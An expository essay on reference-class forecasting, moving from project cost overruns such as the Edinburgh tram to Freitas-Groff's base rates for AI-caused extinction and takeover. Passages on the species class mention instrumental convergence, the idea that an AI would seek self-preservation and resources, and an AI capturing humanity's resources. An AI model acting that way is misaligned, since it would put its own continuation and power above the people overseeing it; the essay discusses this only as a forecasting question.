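# Combining rival reference classes into a single prior for AI catastrophe

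## What a reference class is, and which ones are proposed for advanced AI

Forecasters often estimate the chance of an event from how often it happened in similar past cases. They call the set of similar cases a reference class, and the frequency of the event within that set a base rate. Life insurers, for example, estimate a client's chance of dying within a year from the share of clients of the same age and health who died last year.

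Some researchers have tried the same method on AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction, permanent disempowerment or mass death caused by AI. But advanced AI fits several reference classes. It is a new technology, it might become something like a newly dominant species, and it is one of many things that people have expected to end the world. The base rates of these classes can differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

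### Outside view, inside view and default prior

In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1977) divided a forecaster's information into singular information, which concerns the case at hand, and distributional information, which concerns how similar cases turned out. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, while the sales figures of other novels are distributional. They later called forecasting from the details of the case the "inside view" and forecasting from the outcomes of similar cases the "outside view", as Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*.

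Their argument for the outside view was that people neglect distributional information even when they have it, most famously when they plan projects. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo attributed much of this neglect to a habit of treating every problem as unique. The term "outside view" has since spread to looser kinds of argument, according to LessWrong's *inside outside view*, and EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* cites a 2021 post in which Daniel Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term. Only the original sense, which relies on distributional information, matters for reference classes.

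The outside view gives a starting estimate. In an example from Kahneman, someone who must guess a woman's height, and knows only that she lives in New York City, should guess the average for women there. If they then learn that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team, they should raise the guess. Kahneman calls the first guess a baseline prediction. For AI, the corresponding quantity is a default prior, the probability a person starts from before weighing any evidence specific to advanced AI.

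A default prior need not be a base rate. Kahneman and Tversky made this point in general terms, describing a base rate as a type of data and a prior as whatever probability someone starts with before learning more. Someone's default prior for AI catastrophe may be a base rate, a blend of several, or just a feeling that extraordinary claims need strong proof.

### When one case belongs to several classes

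Suppose 2% of an insurer's clients with a certain heart condition die within a year, as do 0.2% of its clients who run marathons. Alice has the heart condition and runs marathons. The insurer would estimate her risk at 2% if it grouped her with the heart patients and at 0.2% if it grouped her with the marathon runners. Both rates are accurate for their groups.

The reference class problem arises when a case belongs to two classes, neither class contains the other, and the outcome has a different frequency in each. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) traces the problem to the logician John Venn in 1866 and the philosopher Hans Reichenbach in 1949, and adapts its definition from the philosopher Alan Hájek (2007).

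If one class does lie inside the other, Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Marathon runners of Alice's age are a better guide to Alice than marathon runners in general, because they share more with her. The need for reliable statistics limits how far the class can be narrowed, since no other person is identical to Alice in every respect.

The rule does not help with Alice's two tables. Records for marathon runners with the heart condition, who belong to both classes, would settle the matter, but the insurer may have none. Thorn explains in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* that Reichenbach held that nobody can draw a conclusion in such a case without gathering more information about the overlap.

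Roth and Tolbert quote a puzzle from the philosophical literature that shows how much the overlap matters. Of 1,000 people at a rodeo, only 10 paid to get in. Ten people in the crowd are former boy scouts, and nine of those paid. Three people in the crowd are Canadian, and two of those paid. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout there. The chance that he sneaked in is 99% if he is treated as a member of the crowd, 10% if as a scout and 33% if as a Canadian. Reichenbach's rule rules out the 99%, since scouts and Canadians are both narrower classes than the crowd, but it doesn't settle whether to use 10% or 33%.

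In this version, the head counts settle the question. Nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so someone who paid must be in both groups. Only Alfred is in both, so he paid. This answer depends on a fact about the overlap that none of the three percentages includes.

For advanced AI, the overlap contains no past cases, because some species have come to dominate others but no invention has. Gathering more data of the kind Reichenbach wanted would mean waiting for the event we are trying to predict.

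An analyst can reconcile conflicting predictions when there are many of them. If two statistical models disagree about many hospital patients, for example, the analyst can check what happened to those patients. At least one model will prove wrong about them as a group, and the analyst can correct it. Roth and Tolbert show that repeating this step removes large disagreements between models, but they accept that it doesn't help with a forecast about a single individual, and a forecast of AI catastrophe also concerns a single case.

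### Odds and Bayes' theorem

The arithmetic for moving from a default prior to a final estimate is simplest in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1.

Evidence enters through a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem then reads:

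odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The formula follows from the usual version of the theorem. The probability of a hypothesis given some evidence is its prior probability, times the probability of the evidence under it, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. When this expression for the hypothesis is divided by the same expression for its negation, the overall probability of the evidence cancels.

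Suppose Ann's default prior for some catastrophe is 1%, or odds of 1 to 99, and Ben's is 0.01%, or odds of 1 to 9,999. Both then see the same evidence, and both judge it ten times more probable if the catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Ann's odds become 10 to 99, a probability of about 9.2%, and Ben's become 10 to 9,999, or about 0.1%. Ann's odds are still 101 times Ben's, because evidence that two people read in the same way multiplies both their odds by the same factor. Ben would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of 101 just to reach Ann's starting point.

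Odds also make it easier to judge Thorn's own proposal for the cases that Reichenbach thought hopeless. Robert lives in a south-facing flat, and 60% of people in such flats own a car. He also lives on the third floor, where 40% do. Thorn considers all pairs of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident in which either both own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself is one such pair. Both own a car in exactly half of these pairs, so Thorn puts Robert's chance of owning one at 50%. The method amounts to multiplying the odds for the two classes, 3 to 2 and 2 to 3, which gives 1 to 1.

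That looks reasonable for car ownership but goes badly wrong for rare events. If two classes each give a 1% chance of disaster, multiplying their odds gives about 1 in 9,800, yet there seems to be no reason to conclude from two classes that agree on 1% that the truth is a hundred times lower. The method treats 50% as the neutral point, so any class with a lower rate counts as evidence against the event. A sounder calculation would compare each class with the rate in a wider population that contains both. If that rate were also 1%, neither class would be evidence for or against the event, and the answer would stay at 1%. For AI catastrophe, nobody knows what the wider population is or what its rate would be.

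### The proposed classes

Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, assembled six classes for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people across the board:

- Newly dominant species: what happened to other animals after a far more capable one, above all humans, arrived.
- Past technologies: how often inventions that looked threatening or momentous in advance turned out that way.
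- Alleged extinction threats: asteroids, supernovae, biological weapons and other proposed ends of humanity.
- Product defects: how often cars, drugs and food reach the public with serious faults.
- States and corporations: how much organised groups control compared with individuals.
- Incidents with existing AI: the harm that current systems have done, extrapolated to much larger harm.

People disagree about which of these classes fits because they disagree about which features of AI would make it dangerous. The case for the species class is that most arguments for AI risk are about intelligence in general. One of them, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with almost any goal have reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources. If that is right, it should apply to clever animals too, and Freitas-Groff treats the animal record as a test of it. A sceptic can reply that humans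 wiped out other species through hunting, over-harvesting and disease, which have little to do with software. Freitas-Groff answers that these are all ways of using an ecosystem without regard for the other species in it, and that AI could do the same by other means. He grants, however, that humans get to design AI, whereas the species humans wiped out had no say in the design of humans.

Someone who accepts more intelligent species as a reference class for advanced AI still has to decide which species belong in it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has pointed out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. If the class includes every species that became more intelligent than its neighbours, rather than only humans, extinction is a much rarer result.

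The other classes also have weaknesses. AI is most obviously a technology, but no technology has yet caused human extinction, so the estimate depends heavily on the forecaster's starting assumptions and on a subjective list of inventions that once looked threatening. Other alleged extinction threats are a natural comparison for anyone who finds the case for AI risk largely intuitive, but a capable AI might pursue goals, unlike an asteroid. Product defects have the best data but perhaps resemble advanced AI the least. States and corporations are in a sense more intelligent than any one person, but it is hard to separate what they own from what their members own. Existing AI is similar in kind to future AI, but Freitas-Groff himself calls the extrapolation from recorded incidents to billions of deaths tenuous.

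A forecaster should use a fact about AI either to choose the reference class or to adjust the estimate, but not both. Someone who picks the species class because AI may pursue goals of its own, and then raises the estimate for the same reason, counts that fact twice. Someone who starts from asteroids and biological weapons hasn't used the fact yet and can still update on it with a likelihood ratio.

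Critics call the resulting exchange "reference-class tennis" because each side offers the class that suits it and the argument makes no progress. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of rates shows a reasonable range, and that the exercise shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. The last reply seems the strongest. The spread of rates depends on which classes somebody thought to list, so it is an unreliable guide to what is reasonable.

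A deeper objection is that no class fits. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that human extinction from AI is far more unusual than even the oddest events geopolitical forecasters handle, such as the collapse of the USSR. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions have no suitable reference class, such as the demand for nuclear energy in 2000 or the date of a cure for leukemia. They thought an expert had to answer these using only information about the particular case. But they also warned that knowing a case closely makes it seem more unique than it is. They suggested changing the quantity to be predicted, since two unrelated projects may have comparable percentage cost overruns even if their costs can't be compared. Freitas-Groff similarly asks what share of resources a newcomer takes, a question that makes sense for a species, a government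 or an AI.

### Which outcome the number is for

Changing the quantity being estimated may mean that it is no longer the one people were worried about. Three outcomes recur in the debate: extinction, disempowerment and mass death. Extinction means that no humans remain. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses control over its own future, whether or not anyone dies. Mass death needs a threshold, and *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* defines catastrophe as 10% or more of the population being killed within five years. A sudden extinction would also meet that definition, though a slow one might not, and disempowerment could happen without any deaths.

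"Existential risk" covers extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's potential, including disempowerment, so it is at least as probable as extinction. Freitas-Groff uses "takeover" to mean the share of resources otherwise available to humans that AI ends up controlling. Such control could in principle go well for people, so a high figure for takeover doesn't necessarily imply a high figure for disaster.

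Small changes in how a reference class is defined can change its base rate a lot. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a base rate of about 2% a year. If the threshold is raised to 10% of the population, the rate falls to 0.2% a year.

The six classes also differ in the outcomes they cover. The species record can supply both a rate of extinction and a share of resources, while the record of states and corporations supplies only a share of resources. Product recalls supply a rate of faults, and converting that into a rate of extinction requires assuming how often a faulty AI would kill everyone.

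## Reference-class forecasting in project management, where past outcomes are known

Construction is a good field for testing how well reference classes work because planners can compare the final costs of hundreds of completed roads, railways and bridges with what their promoters had budgeted.

### Correcting an expert's guess

Kahneman and Tversky's *Intuitive Prediction* (issued as a report in 1977 and published in 1979) sets out a procedure for correcting an expert's forecast. The expert picks a reference class, describes the distribution of its outcomes, and guesses where the new case will fall. The expert then estimates how well such guesses usually predict results and moves the guess towards the class average, moving it further the less well they predict.

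Collins, in *The outside view*, quotes an example that Kahneman and Dan Lovallo published in 2003. A studio executive expects a film to sell $95 million worth of tickets, while similar films sold $40 million on average. If the correlation between such guesses and actual sales is 0.6, the executive should keep 60% of the gap:

corrected forecast = 40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40) = $73 million

Lovallo and Kahneman give $62 million because their formula removes 60% of the gap instead of keeping 60%. That must be a mistake, since under the formula an executive whose guesses had no correlation with sales wouldn't adjust them at all.

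Kahneman's favourite illustration came from a team he was on that was writing a textbook and curriculum for Israeli high schools. Everyone wrote down how long the job would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and rated their own team slightly below average. The team carried on and took eight years to finish, and its work was used little, if at all.

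The expert knew all this when writing down an estimate of about two years. Kahneman and Tversky called this error the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate the time and cost of their own projects even when they know that most similar projects overran. The story is only one case, though, and its reference class came from one person's memory.

### Reading a budget off past overruns

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg replaced memory with records. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out three steps:

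1. Identify a class of past projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Work out the probability distribution of the outcome across that class.
3. Compare the new project with the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

For costs, the outcome is the overrun, the percentage by which the final cost exceeded the budget at the time of the decision to build. The planner first decides what risk of overspending is acceptable. If it is 20%, the planner finds the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed within and increases the new budget by that percentage. Flyvbjerg calls this increase an uplift.

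In a class of 172 road projects, 80% had cost overruns of 32% or less. A motorway with an initial budget of £100 million therefore needs £132 million to have an 80% chance of staying within budget. If a 50% chance is enough, it needs £115 million, an uplift of 15%.

Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI calculated uplifts like these for the UK Department for Transport, which adopted them in 2004:

| Type of project | Average overrun | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Uplift for an 80% chance |
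|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |

The right column depends on the funder. A government that pays for many projects can offset overruns on some with savings on others, so Flyvbjerg thinks it may accept the 50% level. A city building a single tram line can't do this and should use 80% or more.

Reference-class forecasting doesn't require knowing why projects overrun. Flyvbjerg attributes overruns mainly to honest optimism and to promoters who deliberately quote low costs to win approval, and past overruns include the effects of both.

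### The Edinburgh tram

The engineering firm Ove Arup made the first recorded use of the uplifts in October 2004, when it reviewed the plan for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup instead applied the rail uplifts to the base cost, which gave a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup thought even these figures were probably low, because the uplifts were for projects at final approval and Line 2 was at an earlier stage.

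Nobody can check the £320 million forecast for Line 2 of the Edinburgh tram, because the city merged Lines 1 and 2 into one network and built only part of it. Some accounts compare the forecast with the £776 million that the tram had cost when it opened in 2014, but that figure is for a different line.

The line that opened in 2014 ran from the airport to York Place in the city centre. The council had budgeted £545 million for a longer line, on to Newhaven. It later reported that the shortened line cost £776.7 million, 43% more than that budget. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *The Inquiry Report* gives a best estimate of £835.7 million, 53% over the budget, after adding items that the council had left out, such as the cost of extra borrowing and compensation to businesses.

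*Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2018) puts the project's cost overrun at 52% after inflation. That falls between the rail uplifts for the 50% and 80% levels, so it was fairly ordinary for the class, and a 57% uplift would have covered it. The comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it should, since the overrun would have been larger if the city had built the whole line. A single project also can't show whether an 80% forecast is right, because one project in five should exceed even a correct one.

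Meanwhile, the promoters, who wanted the project approved, had chosen a different way to estimate the risk of overruns. In 2005 they classed the tram as "standard civil engineering", a category for which the government's source study had data on only three projects, all roads. This gave them a starting uplift of 44%, which they cut to 24%, arguing that they were managing risk better. By the final business case in 2007 they had dropped the uplift. Instead, they simulated the risks they had listed and concluded that a 15% allowance had a 90% chance of being enough. Past rail projects had needed an allowance of about 70% for the same level of confidence.

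### Tests of accuracy

Most early tests applied the method to projects that were already complete. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) instead used the budgets that governments had set for 107 large transport projects approved after 2003. Thirty-nine were in the UK, where the government required reference-class forecasts, and 68 were in the US, where planners relied on simulations.

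The British projects overran by 5% on average, compared with 38% in a review of 50 earlier public projects. I would not credit forecasting with the whole improvement.

The earlier projects were a different sample, and not all were transport schemes. An uplift also raises the budget, so overruns would shrink even if planners had chosen the uplift badly.

A better check is whether projects stayed within budget as often as planners intended. British planners aimed for 50%, and 62% of their projects did. American planners aimed for 70% and achieved 53%. With only 39 British projects, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the true rate were 50%, so the British budgets look roughly right. Chance is unlikely to explain the American gap.

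Park's test counted only completed projects, which leaves out any that governments abandoned as costs rose. Thirty-five of the 39 British projects were roads, so the results are weak evidence about rail. When Park compared only the road projects in the two countries, the difference in average overrun was no longer significant at the 5% level.

### Drawing the class differently

Edinburgh later extended its tram to Newhaven, and this time the council commissioned a reference-class forecast. Oxford Global Project's *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project* starts from 152 light-rail projects around the world. The analysts found that new lines overran significantly more than extensions, so they kept only 89 projects. Half of these overran by 17% or less, and 80% overran by 57% or less.

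The older rail class had given 40% at the median and 57% at the 80% level. Moving to the new class cut the median by more than half and left the 80% level unchanged, although newer data may account for some of the change. The council had allowed 26% for risk, and 61% of the past extensions had stayed within that allowance. The Herald later reported that spending on the extension was £207.3 million, exactly the budget. That figure may not be final, since City of Edinburgh Council's *Edinburgh Tram York Place to Newhaven Project Delivery* (2024) describes a project still approaching final close-out.

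Even specialists with the same records can disagree about how broad a reference class should be. Flyvbjerg and Budzier advised against a class of only light rail projects, because their overruns were statistically similar to those of other rail projects and a narrower class would waste data. The Inquiry still recommended that the official guidance include light rail specifically. Statistical tests don't fully settle such questions, because a test on a few dozen projects can easily miss a real difference.

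*Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define “Similar”* (2026), a summary by the researcher who did the work, describes a more systematic check on US mass transit projects. The researcher had an algorithm group projects by track length, number of stations, share of track underground and rolling stock, instead of by labels such as "metro" and "light rail". It did this without using data on costs or delays. The new groups had different distributions of overruns and so required different uplifts, but the summary doesn't give the size of the changes.

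Theising (2024) points out in *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* that when cases are grouped, one near the edge of a group may have more in common with cases just across the boundary than with most of its own group. Theising avoids this by building a separate class for each case from its nearest neighbours.

Theising tested this on the sales growth of 21,808 US firms between 1950 and 2019. For each firm, the method finds past firms with similar characteristics, such as earlier sales growth and profit margins, and uses the spread of their later growth as the forecast. If the forecasts are good, about 10% of firms should end up below the 10th percentile of their forecast, 20% below the 20th, and so on. Using more characteristics, condensed into a few combined variables, improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on the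 forecast horizon.

So one reference class can be better than another, and data can show which. But Theising had thousands of outcomes to compare the candidates against. The method also assumes that the link between a firm's characteristics and its later growth changes little over time.

### Extreme overruns

A few projects go so badly that they distort the average. Flyvbjerg and Budzier examined 63 light-rail projects and classed 6% as outliers, with overruns of at least 143%. Among the 89 extensions in the Newhaven forecast, the mean overrun was 32%, nearly twice the median.

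Means like these are unstable. Suppose 63 projects have a mean overrun of 40%, and one more project comes in at 400%. The mean rises to about 46%, while the median barely moves. In a more extreme distribution, where the share of projects with overruns above x shrinks only in proportion to 1/x, the theoretical mean is infinite and the sample mean never settles, however many projects the planner adds. Sixty-three projects are too few to show whether light rail overruns follow such a distribution.

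Uplifts largely avoid the problem because they use percentiles, although percentiles can shift too. When Flyvbjerg and Budzier compared newer rail data with the 2004 class, the 40th percentile had fallen and the 80th had risen. A budget set at the 80th percentile also doesn't account for how large the worst fifth of overruns are. Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any in the past, and human extinction would be such an outcome.

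### Objections from planners

Critics worry that bigger budgets encourage bigger spending, since contractors tend to use whatever money is available. Flyvbjerg agrees this is a risk and recommends tight contracts and incentives to control costs. Promoters might also lower their initial estimates because they know an uplift is coming. To deter deliberate lowballing, he recommends independent review and penalties, sometimes criminal, for misleading forecasts.

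Flyvbjerg doubted that the method would achieve much where promoters mislead on purpose, because they don't want accurate forecasts. Kahneman told Park that it could still work if independent agencies checked the forecasts. Park's British results support Kahneman's view, though they can't show how much of the earlier error was deliberate.

Another objection is that the future may differ from the past. Flyvbjerg replies that most projects are new only to the people building them. A city may never have built a tram, but other cities have. He concedes that choosing a class is harder when the technology itself is unfamiliar, as it is with advanced AI.

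### What the method needs

Flyvbjerg and Budzier suggest using at least 20 to 30 similar, finished projects. Planners also need a single outcome they can measure the same way each time, and feedback on whether earlier forecasts were accurate.

A forecaster of AI catastrophe can meet the requirement for a single outcome by choosing one, such as extinction by 2100. The other two requirements are much harder to meet because there are no finished cases, and feedback would come too late to improve the forecast or, after an extinction, reach no one.

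Thirty finished projects can give a fair idea of the median overrun because every project has a final cost, but 30 cases would not be enough to estimate the rate of a rare catastrophe. Suppose one forecaster thinks that 1% of cases end in catastrophe and another thinks 0.01%. Thirty cases without a catastrophe would have a probability of about 74% on the first view and 99.7% on the second. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate would be only about 1.35, although the two rates differ by a factor of 100.

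## Turning each proposed class into a probability of catastrophe

Of the six classes that Freitas-Groff assembled for superhuman AI, only the species class contains any extinctions. For the other five, he had to estimate the probability of human extinction from something else, such as how often large asteroids hit the Earth, a run of inventions that didn't kill everyone, or the share of cars that manufacturers recall.

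The table below gives his figures for the first fifty years after superhuman AI arrives. Some rows cover extinction and others cover takeover, which he measures as a share of resources.

| Class | What he counts | Range | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Other species driven extinct | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Newly dominant species | Resources captured | near 0–50% | 6.0% |
| Past technologies | Chance that a threatening invention causes extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
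| Past technologies | Chance that a major invention transforms the world | 1.3–17.8% | 13.7% |
| Alleged extinction threats | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |
| Product defects | Products with a serious defect | near 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| States and corporations | Resources controlled | 4.7–50% | 20% |
| Existing AI | Chance of killing 8 billion people | 0–0.104% | 0.07% |
| Existing AI | Forecast share of the economy | 34.3–69.3% | 30.5% |

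Both rows for existing AI contain errors. The mean share of the economy, 30.5%, is lower than the stated minimum. For deaths, Freitas-Groff gives a geometric mean of 0.139%, higher than the stated maximum of 0.104%. He seems to have copied that maximum from his ten-year table, since his highest yearly figure would come to about 0.5% over fifty years. The species mean is 6.7% in his summary but 8.2% in his detailed section. He calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise, and the decimals mean little. The work still won a second prize of $37,500 in a 2023 essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy.

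Freitas-Groff weights the estimates equally unless he has a reason not to. He reduces the weight of estimates that largely repeat each other, and occasionally raises the weight of one that seems especially apt. Across classes, he gives the most weight to species, then to other extinction threats, and much less to the rest.

Overall, he puts the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The mean is about 0.03% or about 4%, depending on the type of average. He estimates that AGI will end up controlling 5% to 60% of human resources, with a mean of 16% to 26%.

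The range for extinction is narrower than the spread of his own estimates, which include figures as high as 67% for the species class and a mean of about 1 in 18,500 for other extinction threats. The dates don't quite match either, because the first fifty years after AGI would end in 2070 only if AGI had arrived in 2020.

### Moving the boundary of the species class

About half of all megafauna (large animal) species died out shortly after humans reached them, between roughly 40,000 and 4,000 years ago. If humans are the only member of the class, the base rate is 50%.

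Humans are one of eight species of great ape, however, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused. The average for a great ape is therefore 50% divided by 8, or 6.25%. Humans are also one of about 450 primate species, and the average for a primate is 0.11%. He repeats the calculation with genera, which are groups of closely related species:

| New arrival | Megafauna species lost | Megafauna genera lost |
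|---|---|---|
| Humans | 50% | 67% |
| Average great ape | 6.25% | 16.8% |
| Average primate | 0.11% | 0.93% |

The same extinctions support rates that differ by a factor of about 600. Freitas-Groff includes the other primates because many of them use tools and have large frontal lobes. But dividing by 450 treats the arrival of each new monkey or lemur species as a fair test of what a more intelligent species does to its neighbours, which is hard to believe. Dividing by one leaves a sample of a single newcomer, and the hundreds of species that humans wiped out don't make that sample much larger because they all faced the same newcomer.

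The human record also varies by region. Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Someone who expects AI capabilities to jump suddenly could argue for using the higher figures.

Freitas-Groff adds invasive mammals, which bring new abilities to an ecosystem even if they aren't especially clever. Each predator introduced to an island raised the chance that a given bird species died out by about 0.6 percentage points, but introduced herbivores had no measurable effect. He leaves out extinct human species such as the Neanderthals, perhaps the closest match to people facing AI, because the causes of their extinction are so unclear. By his rough count, modern humans might have caused one extinction among about 18 species.

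These extinctions took thousands of years, so he also had to decide how much of the damage an AI would do in fifty years. If AI acts at the speed of a biological species, he assumes that the human-based rates fall to zero over that period. If its speed depends on how much computation it performs, he assumes that it could do in fifty years everything humans have done so far. He gives the two assumptions equal weight, so the figure for this class depends on a guess about AI's speed as well as on fossil evidence.

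### Estimating the rate of an event nobody has seen

No invention has caused human extinction. The simplest estimate of the rate is zero divided by the number of inventions, which implies that extinction is impossible. That estimate is clearly too confident after ten inventions, or even a hundred.

Bayesian statistics avoids this by starting with a distribution over possible rates. Call the unknown rate θ. A common choice is the Beta(a, b) distribution, whose density is proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). If the inventions are independent, the probability that n of them in a row cause no extinction is (1−θ)^n. Multiplying the two expressions gives another Beta distribution, with b replaced by b + n. Its mean is the probability that the next invention causes extinction:

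probability = a / (a + b + n)

Pierre-Simon Laplace treated all rates as equally likely before seeing any data, which means a = b = 1 and gives an estimate of 1/(n + 2). Harold Jeffreys recommended a = b = 0.5, which gives 0.5/(n + 1). *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) compares the two rules and objects that a single predictive probability hides how uncertain the underlying rate is.

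Freitas-Groff uses Jeffreys's version. The table compares it with Laplace's rule and two alternatives.

| Starting assumption | Formula | After 10 inventions | After 100 inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace, Beta(1, 1) | 1/(n + 2) | 8.3% | 0.98% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.5/(n + 1) | 4.5% | 0.50% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 0.01/(n + 1) | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Half the weight on a rate of exactly zero, half on Laplace | 1/(n + 2)² | 0.7% | 0.01% |

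The number a works like an imaginary count of past extinctions. Laplace's rule starts with one imaginary extinction in two imaginary trials, and Jeffreys's starts with half an extinction in one trial. Real extinctions would soon outnumber the imaginary ones, but here there are none, so the numerator comes entirely from the starting assumption.

Before the first invention, both rules put the chance of extinction at 50%. In a report for Open Philanthropy on when AGI might arrive, Tom Davidson called this starting value implausibly high for a first attempt at building AGI. It seems at least as implausible for extinction. The third row starts at 1% instead, and its estimates are a fiftieth of Jeffreys's after both ten and a hundred inventions. Additional harmless inventions lower both estimates but don't change the ratio between them.

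The last row comes from an idea of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, which *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) discusses along with several variants. Haldane gave some weight to a general law holding without exception, which here would mean that no invention can ever cause extinction. If that law starts with a 50% probability, the chance that it is false falls to 1/(n + 2) after n harmless inventions. If the law is false, Laplace's rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next invention causes extinction, and multiplying the two gives the formula in the table. Few people who have thought about engineered viruses would give the law a 50% chance of being true.

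Another approach is to ask which rates the record rules out. If the true rate were 3%, a run of 100 harmless inventions would have a probability of about 5%. The general "rule of three" is that after n trials without an event, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) extends this rule to many kinds of unseen event at once. For ten harmless inventions, the exact bound is 26%, so a record that short rules out very little. Freitas-Groff calculates a stricter bound, the rate at which the record would have had only a 1% probability, and gets 37%.

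### What counts as one invention

Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of historic inventions and picked out those for which he could tell a story ending in something like extinction. His ten-year estimate was 4.5% when he counted them by category and 0.54% when he counted them individually, which implies about ten categories and about 90 inventions.

The two estimates are closer than they look, because one is a risk per category and the other is a risk per invention. A category contains about nine inventions on average, and nine inventions at 0.54% each have a combined risk of about 4.8%. The forecaster still has to decide whether to treat AGI as a single invention or a whole category. AGI will probably involve many systems built by different companies, which favours treating it as a category.

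His third definition takes the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly claim could cause extinction and applies it to the past. This gives the highest of his fifty-year estimates, 6.3%.

Freitas-Groff treats the extinction figures for past technologies as upper bounds because they start from 50% and leave out all other evidence, including humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. He trusts the estimate for transforming the world more because some inventions have done that, so the starting assumption affects it less.

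### Risk per event and risk per year

Other extinction threats, such as asteroids and biological weapons, can strike repeatedly, so their risk depends on how often they occur. Freitas-Groff estimates that a wartime biological attack has a 0.0087% chance of killing all 8 billion people, assuming the death tolls of such attacks follow a power law, in which larger tolls become rarer at a steady rate. He counts six attacks in 200 years. The yearly risk is therefore 0.0087% × 6/200, or about 1 in 380,000.

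A constant yearly risk converts into a risk over T years as follows:

risk over T years = 1 − (1 − yearly risk)^T

Over fifty years, the risk from wartime biological attacks is about 0.013%. The highest figure in the class, 0.056%, is for biological terrorism. Asteroids, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are far less likely to end humanity within fifty years.

Freitas-Groff uses this class partly because extinction from any cause requires almost everyone to die at around the same time, so rates for other causes may show roughly how plausible extinction is in general. He suspects the figure is too low for AI, which might kill people on purpose. But he includes only threats whose size someone has estimated from evidence, and the figure could be too high if AI belongs with the more speculative threats he left out.

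The fossil record provides a rough check on the natural part of this class. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites an estimate, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of ending humanity. Over fifty years, that comes to less than 0.006%. The paper also cites the risk researcher Seth Baum's caution that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that early humans were not. The estimate provides little evidence about AI risk, because AI did not exist for nearly all of that time.

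Whether to express AI risk per event or per year depends on when the danger comes. Suppose the total risk over fifty years is 4%. If it is spread evenly, about 0.8% falls in the first ten years. If the danger comes from the first superhuman system, which either kills everyone soon or never does, all 4% falls in the first ten years.

Averaging Freitas-Groff's classes mixes two assumptions about timing. His mean for other extinction threats grows fivefold when the period goes from ten years to fifty, as a constant yearly risk implies. Over the same change, his mean for threatening inventions rises only from 3.6% to 3.9%, because he treats the invention itself as the event.

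### Defects, incidents and shares of wealth

Probabilities from the class of product defects range from 0.00000002% to 58.5%, a factor of nearly three billion. The top figure is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, for any reason. About 8% of models have a recall that involves a risk of death. The bottom figure is a guess at the chance of dying from recalled meat.

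Recall rates also depend on how strict a society is about safety. Freitas-Groff found that the share of cars with reported defects has risen over time, apparently because people came to care more about safety. He thinks the recall figures are probably too high as estimates of extinction risk, since a fault that kills a driver is much less severe than one that kills everyone. He keeps them because, on some plausible views, any serious fault in a superhuman AI would be catastrophic.

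For existing AI, he fitted several distributions to the number of deaths in a database of incidents. The normal distribution, which has thin tails, and the lognormal both put the annual chance of 8 billion deaths at zero. The Pareto distribution, a power law, put it between about 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 9,600. None of the distributions passed a test of fit. The nonzero estimates come entirely from the choice of a Pareto curve, which he fitted to at most a few dozen deadly incidents and extended to the whole human population.

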